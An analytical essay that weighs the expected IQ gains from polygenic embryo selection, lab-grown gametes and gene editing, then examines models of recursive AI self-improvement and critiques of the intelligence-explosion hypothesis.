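Parents who have *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Companies now offer to rank them by a *polygenic score*, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each of a million or so places where human genomes commonly differ, they estimate how much higher or lower people score for each copy they carry of one version.
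2. They turn these estimates into a formula, score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, where *x* is the number of copies a person has (0, 1 or 2) and *b* is the estimated effect of each copy.
3. A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA and calculates the scores.
4. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score.

The score works much like the evaluators that guide a computer search. People can use it to rank embryos without knowing what any variant does in the brain, so embryo selection doesn't require a theory of how people think.

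The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

gain ≈ *m* × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *m* is the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten embryos *m* is 1.54. If the predictions have a small spread of 2 points, the gain is 1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points. If they have a large spread of 7.5 points, it is 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

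Each additional embryo adds less to the gain. The value of *m* is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain.

The spread depends on how good the score is. Children of the same two parents show about half the genetic variation of the whole population, so if a score accounts for a share *R*² of the differences in IQ between people,

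*s* ≈ 15 × √(*R*² / 2)

This holds only if the score reflects real effects of the child's own genes and the parents are no more alike genetically than two strangers. If people choose partners who resemble them in heritable ways, their embryos vary less.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, did the calculation for a much better score than any that existed. They assumed that common variants account for about half of the differences in IQ and that the score captures the whole effect of those variants. That gives *s* = 7.5, and their table shows a gain of 4.2 points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten, 18.8 from the best of a hundred and 24.3 from the best of a thousand. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant "but likely not drastic" effects over the next fifty years.

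Later estimates were lower. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern started from evidence that common genetic variants explain about a third of the differences in IQ, which limits the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues used the genetic scores then available and estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from five embryos and 3 from ten. They also tested the method on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven.

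The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculated the largest IQ gain this kind of score could ever give. He used a sibling study in which common variants explained 14% of the differences in IQ, and found that selecting among ten embryos would add about 6 points. He notes that one person's IQ result typically changes by about 8 points between two tests a month apart.

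### What the companies claim

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American company, announced a score with larger effects than Gusev's ceiling. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Nucleus advertises a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, which is the expected gap between the highest and the lowest. The company's technical paper acknowledges that parents who would otherwise pick at random gain only half of that, about 7 points.

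| Estimate | Score it assumes | Spread among embryos (IQ points) | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Captures half of all differences in IQ | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Gwern, upper limit | Captures a third | about 6 | 9 |
| Gusev, upper limit | Captures 14%, from sibling data | about 4 | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | The best available in 2019 | about 2 | about 3 |
| Nucleus | The company's own, from 2026 | about 4.6 | about 7 |

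Nucleus says that its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. With *R*² = 0.19 the formula gives a spread of 4.6 points, so the company's figures are consistent. They may also conflict with Gusev's less than they seem to. Nucleus tested its score on a 13-question reasoning test from UK Biobank, a British research database. The same person's results on two occasions correlate at only about 0.61. Nucleus adjusted its result upwards to estimate how well the score would predict ability if the test were perfectly reliable. Without that adjustment the 19% would be nearer 12%, which is below Gusev's 14%. The adjustment is standard and reasonable, because parents care about ability, not luck on one test. But it assumes that a few minutes of verbal and numerical questions measure general intelligence with only random error.

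Scores can also predict well for the wrong reasons. If people from prosperous regions or families share certain variants, a score will attribute the effects of good schools to those variants. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* makes this criticism, which matters a great deal for embryo selection because all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same family. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains the remedy, which is to test whether the score predicts which of two siblings will do better. Herasight, a rival of Nucleus, has tested its own score this way and reports that the effect on the UK Biobank test is 88% as large between siblings as in the population. The effects of education scores usually shrink much more between siblings.

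The scores also work less well for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe, because most of the DNA in the research databases comes from Europeans. Variants in a score are often markers that sit near the variants that affect the trait, and a marker that works in one population can fail in another. Among American children, Herasight's score kept about 89% of its effect in Hispanic children, 66% in African Americans and 59% in East Asians, though the last figure comes from only 136 children. Herasight has not published its full method, so other scientists can't check how accurate the score is.

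A week before Nucleus's announcement, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that it can tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's criticism could be right even if selecting embryos raises IQ on average. Siblings' IQs typically differ from their family's average by 10 or 11 points, and Nucleus's predictions have a spread of 4.6 points, so predicted and actual differences correlate at about 0.44. At that correlation, the higher-scoring of two embryos would turn out more intelligent about 64% of the time.

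The chosen embryo may also never become a baby. The developers of *PEStimate*, a 2026 program that predicts the effect of screening on disease risk, found that earlier models had overestimated the benefit by leaving this out. Suppose each of ten embryos has a 40% chance of leading to a birth, and doctors start with the highest-scoring embryo and work down until one succeeds. The average value of *m* then falls from 1.54 to about 0.96, and with Nucleus's spread the gain falls from 7 points to about 4.5. Many couples also have only about five embryos to choose from.

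All of these gains are predictions. Nobody has measured whether children selected on polygenic scores grow up more intelligent. Gwern dates the first such birth to 2020, so the oldest child is about six. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that clinics should not yet use the technique.

Suppose nevertheless that the gain is 7 IQ points, and that every American child conceived by IVF gets all of it. The share of these children with an IQ above 160 would rise from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 4,900, if IQ scores still follow a bell curve that far from the average. But only about one American baby in forty is conceived by IVF, so the number of such people in the whole generation would rise by about 14%. This would usefully increase the supply of exceptional researchers, but hardly any of them would be more capable than the best researchers today.

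### Lab-grown eggs, repeated selection and gene editing

Larger gains would need many more embryos, and doctors can't safely collect many more eggs from one woman. Biologists are trying to make eggs and sperm from ordinary cells such as skin cells. With 500 embryos *m* is about 3.0, so a score like Nucleus's would give 14 points.

Lab-grown eggs and sperm would also make it possible to select repeatedly without waiting for anyone to grow up:

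1. Make embryos from the eggs and sperm of several donors and score them.
2. Take cells from the best embryos and turn them into new eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make a second generation of embryos, and score those.
4. Repeat for as many rounds as needed, then implant one of the final embryos.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten would raise IQ by at most 65 points after five rounds and 130 after ten. Benson-Tilsen thinks existing genetic scores are good enough. A score that explains 12% of the differences in IQ has a correlation of about one-third with IQ, so raising the score by ten standard deviations should raise IQ by a little over three standard deviations, or about 50 points.

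This assumes that the effects of thousands of variants still add up when one person has far more of the favourable ones than anyone who has ever lived. Chicken breeding provides some evidence. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues compared a 1957 strain of chicken, which researchers had since bred without selection, with a commercial strain from 2005, and gave both the same feed. At eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. So selection can take a trait far outside its original range, but heavy modern chickens are also prone to leg and heart problems. Nobody knows what the equivalent problems would be for a brain. It is also unclear what an IQ of 230 would mean, since the scale compares people with one another.

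Nobody can yet carry out step 2 with human cells. In 2016 a Japanese team including Katsuhiko Hayashi bred healthy mice from eggs they had made from adult skin cells, though only a few per cent of the embryos survived. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs, made the eggs discard half of those chromosomes, and fertilised them. Roughly 9% developed for about six days, and all had abnormal chromosomes. Hayashi estimated that year that usable lab-grown human eggs and sperm were about seven years away. The main obstacle is giving a lab-grown cell the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control what its genes do. Benson-Tilsen says nobody fully understands how to produce the marks that healthy development requires. British law allows clinics to use only eggs from ovaries and sperm from testes.

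Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. The gene-editing tool CRISPR can already do this for a single gene. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Intelligence would be much harder to edit. Each common variant typically changes IQ by a small fraction of a point, so a large gain would take hundreds of edits. Scientists would also have to know which variants cause the effect, whereas embryo selection can use variants that are only correlated with it.

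The edits can also do damage. When Michael Zuccaro and colleagues cut a chromosome in human embryos with CRISPR in 2020, about half of the cuts went unrepaired, and the embryos often lost much or all of that chromosome. Newer tools change single letters without cutting through the DNA, but making many changes at once is still out of reach. Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that it "may be quite a few years away". Dozens of countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos, and since 2015 the United States Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start one.

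Doctors could in principle edit genes in adults' brains, which would avoid waiting for children to grow up. But they would have to reach billions of neurons, and many of the relevant genes act before birth or in childhood. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that the gain in intelligence would be at most two or three standard deviations.

### Why evolution has not done it already

All of these methods face an objection from biology. Intelligence is useful, and evolution has had a long time to work on the human brain. If a simple change could make people more intelligent without any drawback, natural selection should already have made it. Anything that seems to offer such a change probably either doesn't work or has a hidden drawback. Writers on enhancement call this *Algernon's law*, after a story by Daniel Keyes in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse and then a man brilliant.

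In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) accept that the objection has some force and turn it into a test. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why people have not already evolved it. They describe three kinds of good answer.

Conditions may have changed since human intelligence evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For hunter-gatherers who often went hungry, a brain that needed more energy could have been fatal. A brain that used a tenth more energy would need about 40 extra kilocalories a day, less than half a banana, which is no hardship for most people in rich countries. The birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads, but caesarean sections have relaxed that limit.

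People may also want something different from what evolution favours, which is leaving more descendants. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues found that genetic variants associated with longer education had become slightly rarer in Iceland over the twentieth century, because people who carried them had fewer children. Parents could still reasonably want those variants for their children.

Finally, people have tools that evolution lacked. No sequence of small, useful mutations could produce a metal electrode. Evolution is also slow to remove mutations that do only slight harm, so everyone carries many of them. Embryo selection can work against all of these mutations at once, and much faster than evolution does.

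Bostrom and Sandberg's test is better at identifying risky enhancements than at showing that an enhancement is safe. The result is encouraging for a change whose main drawback is that the body needs more food. It is discouraging for drugs that let people sleep less, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand what else it does. An enhancement can also pass the test and still have side effects that nobody thought of. Polygenic scores do fairly well, since the variation they rely on already exists in healthy people, and Herasight found that a higher score usually went with slightly better health. But these findings apply to the ordinary range of scores, so they support choosing among ten embryos much more than they support ten rounds of selection, which could push scores outside that range.

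### Enhancing people before building smarter machines

Some people who fear advanced AI want to enhance humans first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of more capable AI, and Yudkowsky has long suggested using such a pause to make people more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen calls enhancement the only way forward for humanity. Their reasoning is roughly this:

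1. A machine far more intelligent than people would be disastrous unless its designers gave it the right goals.
2. Nobody alive is able to work out how to do that in the time available.
3. Much more intelligent people might be able to.
4. So people should delay such machines and enhance human intelligence first.

Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people who are seven standard deviations above the average in intelligence, a level expected in about one person in a trillion, so probably no such person has ever lived. He prefers this to whole-brain emulation partly because an enhanced person would still have a human brain, a human childhood and a skull that limits further growth. He expects such people to share ordinary human values more reliably than a machine or a simulated brain would.

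The planning objection gives this position some support, since step 2 is the claim that one particular design problem exceeds human ability. But that is hard to know in advance. People have repeatedly solved problems that the best minds of an earlier generation could not, usually because they had more knowledge and better tools. It is also unclear whether higher intelligence would make people safer, since someone able to solve the safety problem could probably also build a dangerous machine sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) expects enhancement to lower the risk from AI but invites counterarguments.

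Time is the most serious difficulty. A child born from an embryo selected in 2026 would not become a researcher until the late 2040s at the earliest. If the powerful methods need another ten years of laboratory work, the first people to benefit would start their careers around 2060. AI systems have gone from clumsy translation to research mathematics in the nine years since Google researchers published the transformer. Benson-Tilsen replies that there is probably enough time, and that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level AI). This is a fair point about the purpose of a pause, but the plan depends on governments agreeing to one and keeping to it for decades.

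The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in the 1990s, in a discussion of Vinge's essay. He argued that people who try to improve anything, including minds, tend to make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. Education and embryo selection both fit this pattern. Most researchers have already had nearly all the schooling worth having, and each extra embryo adds less than the one before. Repeated selection would avoid this problem for a while because every round creates new genetic combinations to choose from, but it would slow down as the useful variants in the original donors ran out.

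Embryo selection also raises ethical objections. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) warns of false expectations, of parents treating children as products, and of stigma for people with less favoured traits, and thinks governments should consider a ban. Cost is another concern. Some companies reportedly charge up to $50,000, according to a UC Davis article in which the historian Emily Klancher Merchant says technology elites are among the keenest users. In the surveys listed in *Iterated embryo selection*, only 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically.

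Some of these worries are weaker for simple selection than they first appear, because choosing one healthy embryo over another does not harm the child who is born, who would otherwise not have existed. But with repeated selection or heavy editing, the first children would be experiments, and they could not consent to the risk. Enhancement-first plans add a problem that parents who merely want a clever child don't face. The plans depend on these children spending their working lives on a task that other people chose for them before they were born, and they might prefer to do something else.

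## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. Its ability to plan will also be limited, and its successor may be harder to design than it was. If difficulty grows faster than ability, the planning objection applies to machines too, and Good's series slows down or stops soon after it starts.

### Whether gains carry over

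Chalmers's argument avoids this problem by assuming what he called the *proportionality thesis*. In the 2012 wording, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the thesis is that an increase of *δ* in the designer's intelligence produces an increase of *δ* in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

A small departure from this assumption greatly changes the outcome. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its designers. If every later machine also improves on its designer by 10%, the level doubles about every seven generations and passes a hundred times the starting level after 49. But if each gain is only nine-tenths of the previous one (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the level never reaches 2.7 times the starting level.

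Chalmers supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing's ability to design things was only a little greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two criticisms of this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, it comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers can answer the second criticism, because his argument works with design ability in place of intelligence. The first is more serious. It doesn't refute the thesis, but leaves it with little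 evidence.

Yudkowsky treats proportionality as one possible answer to the more general question of how large the *returns on cognitive reinvestment* are. A machine can use its intelligence to get faster hardware, more hardware or better algorithms, and then use the resulting intelligence to get more of the same. Yudkowsky illustrates the possibilities with a quantity from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

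If the equivalent number for intelligence is well below 1, he calls the result an intelligence "fizzle". This would happen if performance rose only with the logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work would give 6.908 units of improvement, and adding those units to the next round's work would raise the improvement only to 6.915. If the number is slightly above 1, machines speed up research gradually, much as the world economy has grown by reinvesting what it produces. If it is far above 1, the result is an intelligence explosion.

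Yudkowsky expects high returns, mainly for two reasons. Our ancestors' brains improved a great deal without each step taking exponentially more evolution than the last. Human history may also underestimate the returns, because people have never been able to reinvest the gains from science in larger or faster brains, as a machine could. But the evolutionary evidence covers only the range from apes to humans, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". He presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

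### Naam's model

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam gave a numerical version of the pessimistic case in 2014, in posts that Gwern quotes. Naam thought a mind of level 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of level 1. If the work needed to design a mind of level *N* grows as *N*², he concluded, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself, so each machine would be worse than the one before.

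The *N*² rule does not lead to that result if we take into account what the team has already done:

1. The makers are at level 1 and have built a machine of level 2. That takes 2² = 4 units of work, so a designer at level 1 can do 4 units in one round.
2. The machine is twice as capable, so it does 8 units in a round of the same length. It can build a machine of level √8 ≈ 2.83.
3. That machine does 4 × 2.83 ≈ 11.3 units and builds one of level 3.36.
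4. In general, a machine of level *N* builds one of level 2√*N*. The series continues 3.67, 3.83, 3.91 and approaches 4, because 2√4 = 4.

The 70% figure seems to come from assuming that a designer at level 1 can do only 1 unit of work in a round. A machine at level 2 could then do 2 units and build a successor at level √2 ≈ 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But designers who could do only 1 unit of work could not have built the level-2 machine. Gwern also points out that a machine can always produce an equally intelligent successor by copying itself.

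Naam's second post corrected the starting point. It used a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart, in which a designer of level 1 can create a machine of level 2. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. The table applies the same rule to several kinds of difficulty:

| Work needed for level *N* grows as | First machine | Second | Third | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
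| *N* | 2 | 4 | 8 | None |
| *N*^1.1 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 | 2,048 |
| *N*^1.5 | 2 | 3.17 | 4.32 | 8 |
| *N*² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 4 |
| *N*³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.83 |
| *e*ᴺ | 2 | 2.69 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

Naam was right that most of these series converge, but they converge on levels above the first machine's, and some of the limits are very high. He set level 1 at the ability of the whole team that started the process, so even the *N*² limit is a machine four times as capable as that team, which is neither a collapse nor an explosion.

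The outcome depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured. It also depends on two other assumptions that are easy to miss.

One assumption is that every machine designs its successor from scratch. If it can instead start from its own design and do only the additional work, going from level 1 to level 2 takes 2² − 1² = 3 units. The levels become 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72 and so on. Each step is a little larger than the last, and the step size approaches 1.5. The levels now have no ceiling, although the work still grows as *N*².

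The other assumption is that every round uses the same resources. Gwern objects to this one in particular, because a capable machine could earn money, get more computers and use more computation for the next step. If the resources for each round grow in proportion to the designer's level, the *N*² rule gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without limit. Whether machines could get those resources depends on chips and electricity as much as on design.

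### The growth equation

Economists usually describe the same process with continuous growth instead of separate generations. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research produces economic growth:

rate of increase of *A* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

In the AI version, the symbols have these meanings:

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing.
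- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- *δ* is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* describes how well extra researchers add up. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, then each time *A* doubles, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before.

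Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of computers, *C*. More efficient software lets the same computers do more research, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of increase of *A* = *kA*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

where *k* combines the constants *δ* and *C*^*λ*. Improvements in *A* have two opposite effects on later progress. They increase the supply of researchers, which matters more when *λ* is high, and they use up the easy ideas, which matters more when *β* is high. If *λ* is larger than *β*, *r* is above 1 and growth speeds up.

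In this model each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the doubling before it. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | Faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Exponential |
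| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years | Infinite after 2 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. The version of Naam's model in which machines build on their own designs corresponds roughly to *λ* = 1 and *β* = 2, which makes *r* zero and growth linear.

When *r* is above 1, the curve approaches a vertical line, or *asymptote*, at a definite date. A model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has this shape. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Researchers who use such models expect the equation to stop being accurate before intelligence becomes infinite.

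Tom Davidson, who studies AI growth at the research group Forethought, calls the two sides of the threshold a "software singularity", where doublings keep getting faster, and a "software fizzle", where they keep getting slower. In the passage that *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes, he adds that returns would worsen in practice before anything became infinite, so a singularity would eventually turn into a fizzle. With *r* at 0.8, a fizzle would still make software a thousand times more efficient in two decades.

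This equation describes how much research machines can do rather than how well they think. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, calls the result a "labour explosion" for this reason. It treats the model as something of a lower bound, since machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the planning limit can still matter. If the work doesn't divide into pieces that one researcher can understand, *λ* is close to zero and *r* is below 1 no matter how many copies are running.

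### Estimates of *r*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is about whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate once AI systems can do all AI research. Work on this question also uses the letter *r*, but usually for a different quantity, the ratio *λ*/*β*. This is the number of times that software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Both versions of *r* have their threshold at 1, but the numbers are otherwise different. To convert the ratio into the exponent in the growth equation, use

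*r* = 1 + *λ* × (1 − *β*/*λ*)

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio from the history of several kinds of software. They got about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI research as a whole, with 1.2 in the middle.

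| Estimate | Ratio *λ*/*β* | Exponent *r* if *λ* = 1 | Exponent *r* if *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
| Davidson and Houlden, low | 0.4 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Davidson and Houlden, middle | 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Davidson and Houlden, high | 3.6 | 1.72 | 1.36 |

Nobody can tell from these figures whether growth would speed up or slow down. The historical estimates come from narrow fields with rough records of how much research people did. Researchers also had faster computers every year, so it is hard to separate the effect of their ideas from the effect of running more experiments. Davidson and Houlden's range partly reflects their judgement about how to apply such data to AI research in general.

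The value of *r* also depends on the scale used to measure *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so the same progress gives *r* = 1 for *A* and *r* = 0 for its logarithm. This is a bigger problem for intelligence, which has no agreed unit, than for efficiency, where a doubling means getting the same result from half the computing.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, Naam no longer relies on the *N*² rule. He estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, says he could be wrong and asks for better data. Some newer evidence is less favourable to his view. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evaluation group METR found no strong diminishing returns when it investigated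 AI research at Anthropic that autumn, but the public version of METR's report leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks.

Even an accurate measurement of today's returns would not show whether an explosion will happen. Ord shows that whether growth approaches an asymptote depends on returns at every later level of ability, and strong returns at one level can outweigh weak returns at another. A measured *r* above 1 is therefore only some evidence for an explosion, and an *r* below 1 is only some evidence against it.

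### How long each round takes

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In reality, an AI system has to finish a better design, and usually has to train and test it, before the new version can start work. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the *generation time*. In August 2026 he proved that a vertical asymptote requires two things:

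1. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
2. The gains from all those rounds must add up to infinity.

Suppose every round takes a year and each machine of level *A* builds one of level *A* + *A*². Starting from 2, the level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million after four years. This growth is very fast, but it has no vertical asymptote, because only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. Now suppose each round adds one unit, but the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 years, so the level passes every finite value within that time.

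The generation time must also shrink fast enough to keep the total time finite. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the times approach zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

Solomonoff's argument that computing speed could pass any finite value within four years meets both conditions, because each doubling of speed halves the time for the next. Yudkowsky's nuclear example also shows how much the length of a round matters. The first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. The output grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the pile had reached the same *k* without needing the delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled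 every tenth of a second.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Rewriting the code around a language model can take seconds, designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI system capable, so they would probably run out unless the slower kinds also progressed.

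*The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), a reply to Naam, works through an example of a slow loop. An AI has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes 10 hours of training, an hour to assess and another hour to check that nothing else has got worse. If each trial needs all of the available computers, the AI must test the ideas one after another, which takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Hertling therefore agreed with Naam that an AI would not transform itself within days. Faster thinking would not help in this example, because the testing takes up the time. A form of the planning objection's weak reading therefore applies to machines too. They may come up with ideas much faster than people do, but they still have to spend time testing any idea that they can't evaluate by thinking alone.

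If the time between generations stops shrinking but each generation still multiplies ability by the same factor, growth becomes an ordinary exponential at a much higher speed. Ord expects something like this, with progress starting at the pace of human research, accelerating as machines take over more of the work, continuing at a steady machine pace, and then leveling off near some limit.

Self-improvement could be fast and dangerous even if it never reached a point of infinite growth. If machines did research ten times as fast as people, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

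### Civilisation as the designer

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, gave a different reason for doubt in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed anything more intelligent than themselves, and that a single brain can't do it. In his view, the real designer is civilisation, which consists of many brains working over many generations with the books, tools and institutions they inherited. A machine as intelligent as a person would be one more contributor to this system, so, like a single person, it couldn't build something more intelligent than itself. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools and methods, yet it seems to advance at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

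Chollet is right that machines have to surpass the whole research community that built them. A machine that is better than any individual engineer could still be much worse than that community. But a trained model starts with a large part of what civilisation has written down, and its developers can run many copies of it. Hertling illustrated the advantage of copying with chess, guessing that very strong human players number in the hundreds or low thousands, while millions of computers could run the best chess program. Machines could similarly form their own research community.

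The strength of this reply depends on *λ*. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and a million researchers who make the same mistakes may add little to the first thousand. Chollet can also point out that machines would have to coordinate, as scientists do. His evidence from the history of science is weaker, because scientific discoveries have hardly ever made scientists' brains work better, whereas better AI software would directly improve the machines doing the research.

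### Whether a mind can raise its own intelligence

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021) that although people learn facts and skills, no known mind has made itself fundamentally more intelligent and then used the increase to do it again, as an intelligence explosion requires. He noted that biologists still don't fully understand even the roundworm, so understanding a human brain well enough to improve it may be far beyond any human.

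Chiang also compared the idea to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can translate its own code and produce a faster version of itself. But the new version's output runs no faster than the original's, so repeating the process gains nothing more unless someone writes a better compiler.

Chiang's first point is true, but we should expect it to be true whether or not machines can improve themselves. People can't copy their brains, edit the copy, test it and go back to the original if the edits make it worse, whereas a program can do all of this with its own code and weights. A machine could also build a separate successor, as Good proposed, without changing itself. The worm example is a good argument against redesigning a brain by understanding it, but developers have trained more capable networks without that kind of understanding.

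Chiang's compiler example is a better argument because some existing systems resemble the compiler. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its tools but not the language model behind them, so such gains may run out. To avoid that limit, a system has to improve whatever generates its new ideas. AlphaEvolve took a small step in that direction by speeding up the training of its own underlying model, though faster training doesn't by itself produce better ideas. Chiang's example shows that one kind of self-improvement stops after one round, but it doesn't show that every kind does.

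### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that they will then become orders of magnitude more intelligent at an accelerating rate. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips also fell. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the problem itself causes ideas to run out, no matter who is working on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would become a large one over many rounds of improvement.

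In terms of the growth equation, Thorstad argues that *β* is above zero, which nearly everyone who uses the equation accepts. Growth can still accelerate if *λ* is larger than *β*, because each improvement also adds to the research effort. The chip industry kept up its pace by adding researchers, but it had to hire and pay them, and its products supplied only part of the additional effort. For AI, the extra effort would have to come mainly from the improvements themselves. Thorstad is therefore right that falling research productivity puts the burden of proof on people who predict sustained acceleration.

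He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Researchers have put exponentially more computing into chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and performance has risen only linearly. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

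Whether chess progress follows a straight line depends on the scale. As Ord points out, the Elo ratings that researchers use are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. It is unclear whether Elo or the odds better represent intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument from performance, but it doesn't help his opponents much, because they would also have to say which scale they mean and why growth on it matters.

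### Whether the limit is high or low

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. For example, a program can become excellent at translation without getting any better at designing translation programs. Among his other objections, Walsh sees no reason why runaway improvement should begin at human intelligence, since it has no special place on the scale of intelligence.

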